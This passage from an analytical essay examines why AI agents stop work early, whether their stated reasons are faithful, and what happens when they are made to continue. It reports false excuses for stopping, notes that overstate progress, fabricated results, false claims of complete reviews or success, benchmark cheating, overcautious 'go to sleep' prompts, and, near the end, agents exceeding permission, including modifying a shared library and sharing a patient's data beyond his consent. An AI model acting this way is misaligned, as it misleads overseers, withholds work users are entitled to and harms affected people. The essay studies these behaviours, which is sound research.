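The grids give some evidence that models misjudge length. The longest answer needs only 24 moves, each on a short line. The paper's estimate of 7,000 tokens assumes that the model redraws the grid after every move, which the instructions don't require. Twenty-four short lines fit easily in a reply, so if the judges read those remarks correctly, the models that made them badly misjudged how much they had to write.

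### Training the worry away

Removing worry should give the best evidence on whether it causes failure. Igbinedion and colleagues collected correct Hanoi solutions from several models, discarded those whose reasoning contained worry, and trained OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B to imitate the reasoning in the rest. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same amount of correct reasoning without filtering out the worry. They trained both copies on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested them on puzzles with odd numbers. Neither copy was trained on grids.

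| Test puzzle | Solved before training | Solved after worry-free training | Solved after training on all correct reasoning | Worry before and after worry-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% | 0.28 → 0.12 |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.63 → 0.34 |
| 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% | not reported |
| 7×7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | not reported |
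| 9×9 grid | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not reported |

Training roughly halved how often the model expressed worry. The paper takes this as proof that the failures come from changeable behaviour rather than a lack of ability.

The results for seven disks contradict this. After training, the worry rate fell from 0.63 to 0.34, a drop of about nine attempts in 30, while the number of solved puzzles rose from one to two. Seven disks take 127 moves and fewer than 2,000 tokens, so any claim that the answer wouldn't fit was false. Yet the model nearly always failed, with or without the worry. About 20 of the 30 attempts after training contained no worry, and at most two of those succeeded. Much of the worry at this size therefore accompanied a real limit on the model's ability. The model correctly expected to fail but wrongly gave a lack of room as the reason.

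With five disks, a size GPT-OSS-20B could usually manage, the worry rate fell by about five attempts in 30 and the model solved two more puzzles. One would expect this if some of the worry had been keeping the model from solving puzzles, but a difference of two could easily be luck.

The largest gain was on the 5×5 grids, where the number of puzzles solved rose from one to nine out of 30. The copy trained on all correct reasoning solved seven. So training without the filter for worry accounts for six of the eight extra solutions, and the filter could account for only the other two. The paper doesn't report how often either copy expressed worry on grids, so even those two may be unrelated to worry.

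The filter made a bigger difference on Hanoi. With five disks, the copy trained on all correct reasoning fell from 23 solved puzzles to 14, while the copy trained on the filtered reasoning rose to 25. The gap is too wide to attribute to chance. But reasoning that expressed worry was also longer, and some models expressed it far more often than others, so discarding it shortened the average training example and probably changed the mix of models that produced the examples. Either of these changes, or the removal of the worry itself, could have helped.

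The retrained model, however, produced up to 38,000 tokens of reasoning even when its answer was wrong. A user who pays by the token might have preferred the original model's false claim that the puzzle was too long. Igbinedion and colleagues still regard the change as progress, because the model now fails when it reaches the actual limit of its ability.

### Why these models gave up so often

Two of the six models expressed worry in about two thirds or more of their failures. But in the studies of infeasible tasks and hard arithmetic puzzles, most models hardly ever declined unless invited to. These results contradict each other less than they seem to.

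The studies counted different events. The arithmetic study counted answers in which the model declined to solve the puzzle, while the judges in the Hanoi study counted remarks in the reasoning, including some from attempts that later succeeded.

The remarks also concern the budget rather than the model's ability, so a model that rarely says "I don't know" may still say that a list is too long.

The biggest difference is probably the length of the answer. An answer to an arithmetic puzzle takes one line, right or wrong, so a model can guess without writing much. Even a wrong answer to a ten-disk puzzle takes about a thousand lines. If training has made long outputs less likely, for instance through length penalties, that should affect answers to the disk puzzle but hardly affect answers to the arithmetic puzzle.

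All six models date from 2025, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current models. The difference between the two kinds of task is more likely to last. An agent with 210 files still to convert has a task more like the ten-disk puzzle, because the agent has a method that works and a lot left to write.

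## Why models stop early, and whether the reason they give is the real one

The agent with 210 files left has little reason to doubt its ability. If it stops and writes "I cannot finish this", something other than doubt may have caused both the stop and the sentence. In that case, step (a) of the inference fails, because the statement doesn't express a judgement about ability.

### One experienced user's account

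Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, often leaves Claude models to work unsupervised for long periods on large, difficult tasks. In 2026 he described a drive to stop early in two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They skipped big parts of a task or ignored instructions to keep going until some condition held, and the reasons they gave made little sense. Sometimes, when he had set precise criteria for stopping, the model checked them, concluded that its work didn't yet meet them, and stopped anyway with an excuse. This tended to happen after a period of little progress, though he said the model would have made more progress if it had kept working.

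If a model stops just after finding that its work doesn't meet the criteria, it isn't stopping because it mistakenly thinks the work is finished. Greenblatt doesn't think the models lie in any obviously deliberate way, and he finds it hard to tell whether they "believe" their excuses.

This is one experienced user's observation. He gives no counts, his tasks are harder and longer than most people's, and both models have since had several successors. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that these faults would become much rarer within a year.

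Benchmarks support part of the account. In the patient-care tests of Vasudevan and colleagues, 97% of the runs that agents finished early included at least one operation. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave agents 104 tasks, each to build a whole software repository, and counted how often they declared themselves finished within 100 turns. Qwen3-Thinking did so in 49.0% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. GPT-5 did so in 13.4%. In another 84.5% it never declared itself finished, and it tended to stop and wait for guidance, with questions like "should I proceed?"

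These counts don't show that the reasons were false, though. The patient-care agents, for instance, mostly hadn't found the route through the case, which is a lack of ability whether or not they mentioned it.

### What might produce the stop

Greenblatt suggests several causes, all of them guesses, and some of his own observations count against them.

One reason models stop early is the length penalty. The earlier arithmetic showed that it can make a model give up on a task it might have finished, but it can also end work that is going well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's work has a 60% chance of being right, and that 10,000 more tokens of checking would raise this to 64%. If training deducts 0.005 for every 1,000 tokens, the checking gains 0.04 and loses 0.05, so the model scores higher by stopping. A user who counts 1,000 tokens as a loss of only 0.001 would lose 0.01 for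 the same gain, and so would want the checking done. The table continues the example, with each further 10,000 tokens helping a little less.

| Extra tokens | Chance of success | Training reward (0.005 per 1,000) | Value to the user (0.001 per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 30,000 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 40,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

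The model gets the highest reward by stopping at once, but the user would benefit most if it continued for at least 30,000 more tokens. Its chance of success would keep rising, so it stops because more tokens would lower its reward, not because the task is too hard. If it then writes "this is as far as I can take it", that statement is false.

The reward in this example also ignores what the model writes when it stops. A true explanation and a made-up excuse get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the true one. If a person or another model also rates the final message, a convincing excuse might even get a higher reward than an admission that the rest wasn't worth the tokens.

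A length penalty from training could override a direct instruction to continue. Greenblatt describes a similar case in which he gave Opus 4.6 a hard maths problem and told it to answer at once without reasoning. It often reasoned anyway, though it obeyed when the problem was easy. Presumably training had rewarded a correct answer more than the requested format. But a length penalty should discourage all unneeded work, and *Termination Lag* (2026) found coding agents that kept working well after they had produced a correct fix. This is evidence against the length penalty as an explanation, although the agents may not have known that the fix was correct.

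Models may also stop early because they were trained without compaction. In software that can't compact the history, a run ends when it fills the context window, and half-done work may score nothing. A model would score higher by wrapping up just before that point, and the habit could persist in software that does compact. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 stop a big task right before it ran out of context. He saw this much less in Opus 4.6 with a million-token window. But Opus 4.6 also stopped long before compaction was near. The explanation doesn't predict this unless the habit carried over from training on shorter contexts or the model misjudged how much context it had left.

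Stopping to avoid compaction might be sensible when summaries lose too much information. Greenblatt would still want the model to give that as its reason rather than claim that the job is done.

Some early stops may be due to chance. An agent decides many times whether to go on, and a single wrong decision to stop ends the job. Wrongly continuing only adds a little work. If an agent wrongly stops at 1% of its decision points, it gets past 100 of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so nearly two thirds of its runs would end early.

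Greenblatt doubts that luck explains most of what he saw, because strong instructions to be thorough didn't fix it and he never saw the models being absurdly thorough. I give the second reason less weight than he does, because needless extra work is the error users are least likely to notice. Haoxing Du, who commented on his account, also reported that the same models tend to do the opposite and keep working without being asked.

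In large projects, many copies of a model may work in turn and leave notes for one another. Greenblatt saw copies that had finished their own part write that the whole project was complete and in great shape. Later copies read this and tended to repeat it, even when they found evidence against it. He can't say why the notes overstate progress, since a note claiming that much work remains ought to spread just as easily. Spread through notes also can't explain the first false note, and it explains little about an agent that works alone in one unbroken context.

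Developers also train models not to get stuck in endless loops, and this training may lead them to stop in any situation that resembles being stuck. That would explain why models stop after a period without progress, but not why an agent stops in the middle of steady work. Greenblatt's only evidence for this explanation is that the models sometimes seem to try hard to avoid loops.

A commenter proposed an alternative cause unrelated to rewards. Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to continue texts that people wrote. Many of these texts end with a summary of what someone has done and what comes next, so a model that has just written such a summary will probably stop there too. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case that seems to fit this explanation, in which Qwen3.7-Max was given a research task to carry out on its own. After four turns and about 65 seconds,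 it wrote "Stopping. I've completed Stage A (Ideation)", set out a hypothesis, and wrote that it was ready for the next instruction. It had run no experiments. The message would have suited a conversation in which a person approves each stage.

Imitation of human text can't fully explain why models stop early. Large models learn from broadly similar text, yet their rates of early finishing in *NL2Repo-Bench* ranged from 0% to 49%. Later training must at least strengthen or suppress the tendency.

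Another commenter had heard that the scoring programs used in training often check only part of the task. A model could then skip the unchecked part without losing reward, and even a small length penalty would push it to do so. This is hearsay, but it fits Greenblatt's wider impression that such faults are worst on work that is hard to check. However, he also saw the model stop early when it only had to improve a number it could easily measure.

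Several of these causes could act together, but logs might help to separate them. Stops caused by compaction would come near the end of the context window, those caused by imitation would come at the end of a stage, and those caused by pure chance would be spread evenly over all the agent's decisions. None of these causes requires the model to have judged the task beyond its ability. A model might also understate its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and we can't rule that out from its words alone.

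### "Go to sleep"

In the spring of 2026, many people noticed Claude proposing to stop for a quite different reason, that the user should go to sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described hundreds of complaints on Reddit, some of them months old. Claude told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another wrote that Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning and suggested resuming work "in the morning".

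These messages cite the user's need for rest, and the time of day provides a partial check on that reason. If a message appears at 8:30 in the morning, a late hour can't be the cause. This also casts doubt on the seemingly considerate messages that appear at one in the morning, which may have the same cause as the mistimed ones and be right only by coincidence.

Users and outside experts proposed several explanations:

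- Anthropic wants Claude to look after people. IBM (2026) quotes the company's constitution for Claude, which asks it to pay attention to user wellbeing and not to encourage excessive engagement.
- Anthropic wants to save computing power by keeping conversations short.
- Claude is repeating what people write in similar situations. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, favours this explanation.
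- A system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before a conversation, is steering the model. Leo Derikiants, who co-founded an AI research lab, raised this possibility.
- The context window is nearly full, and this makes closing phrases such as "good night" more likely. Derikiants suggested this too, and a Reddit user thought that Claude was too polite to say that the chat had grown bloated.

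Quiroz-Gutierrez considers the first two unlikely, because Claude gets no information about a person's usage and Anthropic had just arranged for more computing capacity. Neither argument is strong. Claude can remark on a long session without usage records, because the whole conversation is in its context, and a company with more capacity may still want to conserve it.

A better argument comes from Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic. In a post that Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, dates to May 11, he called the messages a "bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. This suggests that the habit was unintended, since companies don't usually say they hope to fix a feature they intended. According to IBM, he added that Claude sometimes told him during the day to go to sleep, and that the advice was useful when right but at times too "coddling". But calling the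 habit a tic doesn't explain what causes it, and Anthropic hadn't given Quiroz-Gutierrez an explanation by the time the article appeared.

The system-prompt explanation can be partly checked, because Anthropic publishes these prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from November, has a long section on user wellbeing. The section covers topics such as crises, self-harm and disordered eating, and tells Claude to care about users' physical as well as mental health, but it doesn't mention sleep or breaks. The prompt also describes a reminder that Anthropic may add to long conversations, with the stated purpose of helping Claude keep to its instructions. Opus 5 came out after the complaints, so its prompt is only weak evidence about the models people complained about.

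If a full context window explains the messages, they would be related to context anxiety. IBM calls this explanation perhaps the most believable, but nobody quoted in these articles compared how full the window was in conversations with and without the messages. It is also the only one of the five explanations under which a proposal to stop would be some evidence of how well further work would go.

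Exame describes a similar habit in ChatGPT, which began mentioning goblins and trolls in unrelated answers. OpenAI traced it to a playful personality option called "Nerdy". A reward signal used to train Nerdy had favoured answers with fantasy-creature metaphors in 76.2% of cases, and the habit had spread to answers for people who never chose the option. OpenAI could find this out because it had the training records. Users had no such evidence, even if they asked ChatGPT about the goblins.

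### Whether stated reasons match causes

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones by asking it a question, then asking again with a misleading hint in the prompt. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint had an effect, and the researchers check whether the model mentions it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the answer changes but the written reasoning stays nearly the same and never acknowledges the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

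Other results are more favorable to the models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, gave substantially more faithful accounts than models that don't reason first, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites cases of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

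An agent may well need written reasoning to track down a bug, but it doesn't need any to produce the marker that ends its turn. If reasoning stays faithful because the model needs it, then the agent's stated reason for stopping is less trustworthy than the reasoning it wrote while debugging. This is an extrapolation, because none of these hint experiments planted a cause for stopping. An experiment could do that by changing the apparent size of the context window, as Cognition did, and then check whether the model's stated reason changes too.

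The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their test had four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data, differing in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
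3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A separate study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), found that explanations also helped human readers make such predictions.

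Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. They infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one such case, a driving dilemma, going straight kills four men and swerving kills four women. GPT-5.2 went straight, explaining that when the numbers are equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The stated principle applies equally to both versions, so it doesn't explain the difference. Each model answered each case only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

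So a stated reason is usually somewhat informative but occasionally misleading. How far this applies to stopping is unclear, because the test used short, one-off classifications, while an agent stops after a long history.

A user might instead ask the agent what would have had to be different for it to continue. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested this by asking models for a small change to the input that would reverse their own decision. Models could suggest changes so large that they trivially worked, but they were unreliable when the change had to be small. They didn't try to predict their own behaviour unless told to, and telling them to didn't help significantly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better, and that one way of prompting for such explanations made them less faithful even though they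 looked more like human reasoning. Pressing an agent for a fuller account of why it stopped could have the same effect.

### Whether models can observe their own states

A model's explanation for stopping, like its forecast of success, can help predict its behaviour even if the model has observed nothing about itself. To be a true report of why the model stopped, the explanation would have to depend on whatever inside the model made it stop.

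People often misidentify the reasons for their own choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused their choices. The survey describes the evidence on models as mixed.

In the best-known positive result, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a steering vector to push a model's internal activity towards a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude models detected such changes some of the time. But he warns in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that models' reports about themselves are often inaccurate and that some are confabulations, invented accounts that the speaker may believe.

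Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by registering that something is unusual, without representing what has happened to its internal activity. They added a third condition that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without tampering with its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported tampering here too, even when explicitly told to distinguish it from the prompt's effect. The researchers couldn't test the Claude model Lindsey had used, because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

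They also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' internal activity. In one, the labels recorded how strongly a model held to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of these labels with 48% accuracy, while a simple classifier that received only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%. A model can therefore succeed at the task without any access to its internal activity.

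*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues for a more favourable reading. Its researchers also changed a model's internal activity without changing its visible input, then traced how that change led to a report. They conclude that, before answering, the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Singh and colleagues had called for this kind of internal evidence. Neither paper directly addresses a model's decision to stop.

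*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) comes closer, because it studies habits acquired in training. The researchers trained a model to act on certain preferences and asked about those preferences in a separate conversation. The model learned the behaviour much earlier in training than it learned to describe it accurately. If the same holds for stopping, a length penalty could teach a model to end long jobs early well before it can report that habit. If asked during that period why it had stopped, the model would still give an answer, perhaps that the window was full or that the rest was too hard.

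A user can still check such an answer by supplying whatever was reported missing, as with write access earlier. If an agent stops, citing a full context window, and then continues in a fresh one, that gives some support to its explanation. But any new message might have restarted the work, so the user would also need to test whether a plain request to continue has the same effect in the original window.

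## What happens when the model is made to continue

Asking the model to continue is also the most direct test of step (c), the claim that it would fail if it went on. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) ran this test on two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The models worked as agents on 41 security tasks involving publicly known software flaws with existing fixes. Each task has 16 goals, from easy to very hard, and a program checks which goals the agent has reached.

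In some runs, a reply without a tool call ended the job, as it does in the basic agent loop. In others, the software sent the agent back to work after every such reply and compacted the history when it grew too long. Every run could last up to 2,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the model.

When the agents were free to stop, they rarely used the whole allowance. DeepSeek ended 119 of its 123 runs itself, and MiMo ended 114 of 123.

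| | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Average goals reached when free to stop | 3.07 | 3.02 |
| Average goals reached when made to continue | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Continued runs that reached more goals after the first stop | 53 of 116 | 22 of 41 |

About half of the first stops were therefore premature. But even the agents that had to continue reached only about five of the 16 goals on average. An agent that stopped and wrote "I cannot finish this" would usually have been right about finishing, although it could often have got further. (Not every stop came with such a statement, since some agents stopped because they thought they were done.)

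The extra progress was expensive. On the 21 easier tasks, a DeepSeek run cost $0.21 when the agent was free to stop and $3.36 when it had to continue, while the average number of goals reached rose from 3.51 to 5.95. The early goals therefore cost about $0.06 each, and the additional ones about $1.29 each. The scoring also favoured continuing, because later mistakes couldn't take away credit for goals the agent had already reached.

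Progress also slowed sharply. DeepSeek gained 1.57 goals per run between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same span, the share of its turns spent trying to stop rose from 1.0% to 41.9%.

A cluster of attempts to stop seems to be a much worse sign than a single one. Kang and colleagues looked for points where at least four of the last 20 replies were attempts to stop. From there until the next compaction or the end of the run, DeepSeek made no further progress in 96.1% of cases and MiMo in 99.6%. This may be partly because such clusters tend to occur late in a run, when progress was rare anyway. The study doesn't compare them with equally late stretches that had no cluster.

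### Goals the agent had called impossible

Some summaries that the agents wrote during compaction contained an impossibility judgement, a written conclusion that a goal could not be achieved. Kang and colleagues had another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, label 1,097 summaries. It counted "this goal is impossible" but not "this approach failed". Two of the researchers checked 50 labels and rated 92% of them correct on average. At least one impossibility judgement appeared in 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's.

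The researchers then compared runs of the same model on the same task and goal. DeepSeek reached 10.6% of the goals it had called impossible, and 21.8% of goals in runs where it had not called them impossible. For MiMo the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the judgements track ability, because the two groups had different chances of success from the start. Agents could only call a goal impossible if they hadn't yet reached it, whereas the comparison group also includes goals that agents reached before writing any summary.

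This effect can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model attempts the same goal in 108 runs and reaches it early in eight. In half of the remaining 100, it judges the goal impossible, but it does so at random, so five runs in each half go on to succeed. The success rate is then 5 in 50, or 10%, after an impossibility judgement and 13 in 58, or 22%, without one. These rates are almost exactly DeepSeek's, although the judgement in this example carries no information about whether a run will succeed.

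Differences in difficulty between goals could also widen the gap. Each task had at most three runs, and a harder goal is likely to have more runs that call it impossible, so harder goals may make up more of that group. But the comparison leaves out any goal that every run on a task called impossible. The judgement was probably right most often on those goals, so it may be more accurate overall than it appears in this comparison.

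The successes are easier to interpret. In 43 cases for DeepSeek and 18 for MiMo, the agent reached a goal it had called impossible earlier in the same run, which shows that the judgement was false. Each case is one goal in one run, so a single breakthrough could account for several of them.

The true share of false judgements may be higher than 10.6% or 13.7%, because the agents might have reached some of the goals they missed if they had had more turns or a better approach. The judgement itself may also have contributed to some failures. After compaction, a model that reads "this cannot be done" no longer has all the evidence behind that conclusion in its context.

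Agents did stop sooner after reading a summary that called some goal impossible. DeepSeek worked for an average of 66 turns before stopping after such a summary, compared with 116 after other summaries. For MiMo, the averages were 81 and 109. These averages exclude stretches in which the agent didn't stop before the next compaction or the end of the run. For MiMo, this excluded 65 of the 501 stretches that began without an impossibility judgement but only five of the 108 that began with one, so the real difference is probably larger.

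The pessimistic wording may not have caused the earlier stops, because a stuck agent is more likely both to write a pessimistic summary and to stop again soon. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty or earlier progress could explain the pattern, and call for controlled comparisons from similar starting points.

If the wording does have an effect, the effect would resemble what Greenblatt saw when later copies of a model repeated a false note that a project was complete. "It is finished" and "it is impossible" both give the next copy a reason to stop. A cautious reader of an agent's notes would therefore treat a report that three methods were tried and failed as a finding, but would treat the conclusion that the task cannot be done as a guess.

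### Persistence without a route

Agents in the patient-care tests mostly stopped before they ran out of actions. Giving Gemini 3.7 Flash a verified route roughly tripled its share of fully correct runs. Vasudevan and colleagues found that the same help raised the share for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 from 44.0% to 97.2%. The action limit stayed the same, so both models could usually have finished within it instead of stopping early.

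But besides keeping the agents working, the route laid out the steps to take, the evidence each one depended on and any waiting times. Vasudevan and colleagues didn't test a version that only rejected the "finish" call, so we can't tell from their experiment how often persistence alone would have worked.

Of the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the limit, 146 had only actions or forms left to complete. These runs are the most likely to benefit from a simple "keep going", although some of the agents may still have lacked a permission they needed. In the other 688, the agent still had to find or confirm at least one required piece of information.

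A comparison between models also suggests that persistence alone doesn't prevent failure. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used an average of 127 actions per case and hit the limit in 54% of its runs, but reached all the required outcomes in only 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 used an average of 71 actions and reached them in 81.6%. Inkling is a weaker model, so its extra actions may have helped, but they didn't make up for the difference in ability.

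Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested what happens when software prevents an agent from stopping. Their agents had to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 different items, such as files matching a description, in real software projects. An agent succeeded only if a checker confirmed the full number. In the "stop blocked" condition, the software rejected any attempt to finish or to ask the user a question before the checker had confirmed that number. In another condition, the software also tracked progress. It removed items the agent had already submitted, and when the agent repeated a search, it moved on to the next page of results.

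The table shows the share of 36 tasks completed in each condition. The researchers ran each model in two different kinds of agent software.

| Model | Agent software | Free to stop | Stop blocked | Stop blocked and progress tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Native | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | LangGraph | 8.3% | 2.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Native | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
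| GPT-4.1 | LangGraph | 30.6% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Native | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | LangGraph | 16.7% | 22.2% | 77.8% |

Preventing the agents from stopping helped a little. In total across the six rows, they completed 43 of 216 tasks when they were free to stop and 55 when they weren't. But some of the extra work was repetition. The share of GPT-5.4's submissions that were duplicates rose from 11% to 22% in one kind of software and from 66% to 74% in the other.

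Tracking progress helped far more, though partly because the software did some of the agent's job. In a test not shown in the table, Cai and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a general-purpose memory system and left it free to stop, and it completed 72.2% of the tasks. Losing track of the work seems to have been a bigger problem than stopping too soon, although the memory systems differed from the other software in other ways too.

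In a second set of tasks, the agents had to work through lists of small edits and checks. They completed none of the lists when they were free to stop or when the software blocked stopping, and between 25% and 50% of them with tracking. An agent that was blocked from stopping could use up its budget repeatedly inspecting the same item, without submitting anything or falsely claiming to have finished.

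A model may also fail to benefit from a larger budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an ordinary search agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 30.7% of a set of Chinese web-search questions with a budget of 30 tool calls, and did no better with any larger budget. Another agent, which took its remaining budget into account and checked its own answers, improved from 29.8% with three calls to 37.4% with 200. The ordinary agent rarely opened the web pages it found, though using the extra calls to do so might have helped.

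*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that kept querying a source that never returned anything useful. When the prompt stated how many actions were available, the agents tended to answer on the last one. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 actions moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled the calls to the failing source, but did not improve their success rate.

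Allowing agents to give up didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers told them they could answer without evidence, the small model Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but not at the right times. On 55% of the questions where the source recovered after three failures, it answered before it had received any real result. Telling these agents to continue or allowing them to stop changed when they stopped, but didn't make that decision depend more on the evidence.

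### When more work makes things worse

Continuing can also be a mistake when the job is already done. *Termination Lag* measured this by saving an agent's code after every step and later checking each version with tests the agent never saw. In the main experiments, the median successful run took between 35% and 60% of its steps after the first correct fix, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

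Some of the extra steps were useful. About half to two thirds were checks, such as running tests, and an agent that can't see the final tests needs some way to check its work. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong answer.

That risk can cancel out the benefit of making agents continue. Suppose 100 agents stop, 60 with correct work and 40 with incorrect work, and the software makes them all go on. If the extra round repairs 10% of the incorrect work, it gains four successes. If it also breaks 4% of the correct work, it loses 2.4, for a net gain of 1.6. If it breaks 8%, it loses 4.8, for a net loss of 0.8. The 10% repair rate is invented, and agents made to continue after they consider the job finished might break correct work more often than the agents in the study did.

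Making the agent continue looks more worthwhile when it has said that the work is unfinished, because there may be less finished work to damage. In the case of the three hundred files, the agent could keep a copy of the ninety it had converted, and then further work could use tokens without putting those files at risk. It can still use a lot of tokens, as happened on infeasible tasks.

### False reports of success

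An agent under pressure to finish may also claim a success it hasn't achieved. *DecepEval* (2026) includes a security task in which an agent had to cancel login credentials. The procedure required an independent check before anyone could mark the job complete, but an added instruction urged the agent to proceed and report success. The agent recognised the conflict and reported the job as complete anyway. The added instruction asked for a favourable report as well as more work, so we can't tell what pressure to continue would have done by itself.

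Some agents fabricate results without such an instruction. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents by making tools or files fail during a task. One agent couldn't find the dose of a drug, so it picked a number and gave a plausible explanation. Others used a different file and presented its figures as if they came from the one the user had named. In the worst cases, agents wrote whole documents themselves, such as medical records, and saved them under the requested filenames.

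Greater ability doesn't necessarily reduce this problem. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more. A model that always finds some way to pass will look more persistent than one that says the task is impossible.

But agents also make false claims when they stop too early. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files that fitted within their context windows and explain what they had covered. The prompts applied no pressure. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't look at every file, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as looked at.

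| What the agent reported about an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that it had not covered everything | 152 | 19.6% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

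*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failed runs on everyday app tasks by agents that explicitly announced when they were done. In 75.8% of these failures, the agent claimed success although the apps' records showed otherwise. These false claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after very little exploration. More work might well have prevented some of them.

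Making an agent continue could therefore reduce false reports on tasks it can do and increase them on tasks it can't. None of these studies tested this by varying only how long an agent had to work and counting its false claims. A second experiment by Smyth and colleagues came closest, by requiring some agents to hand parts of the review to other agents. These agents covered more of the files, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

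### Going beyond the request

An agent that keeps going can also do things nobody asked for. The commenter Du, who works on AI models for weather forecasting and had seen Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 continue unprompted, gave three examples.

In one case, Du asked Opus 4.6 for help with running a forecasting model and mentioned planning to run it on another machine. Claude proposed to check whether a graphics processor was free, write the script and launch it. In another, a chat bot based on Opus 4.6 proposed rerunning an analysis and asked whether that sounded good. The bot took the reply, "bye for now I'm busy", as permission to go ahead. Du concedes that both instructions could have been clearer.

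In the third example, a colleague was using Claude Opus 4.5, which noticed that a software library lacked a feature it needed. Claude copied the library, changed the main version that other people use, and reinstalled it. The colleague hadn't wanted this. An agent that stopped to say "this library can't do what you need" would have reported a real obstacle and left the decision to the colleague.

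Du thinks developers may have trained this tendency into the models because earlier agents gave up too easily. That is a guess, but it fits the conflicting complaints about these models. Training an agent not to give up could also make it less likely to stop and ask.

In the patient-care tests, agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs but broke at least one rule in 254 of them, most often by acting without the patient's permission. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter let Claude Opus 5 contact his primary care office. Claude later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing his consent, which covered only the primary care office.

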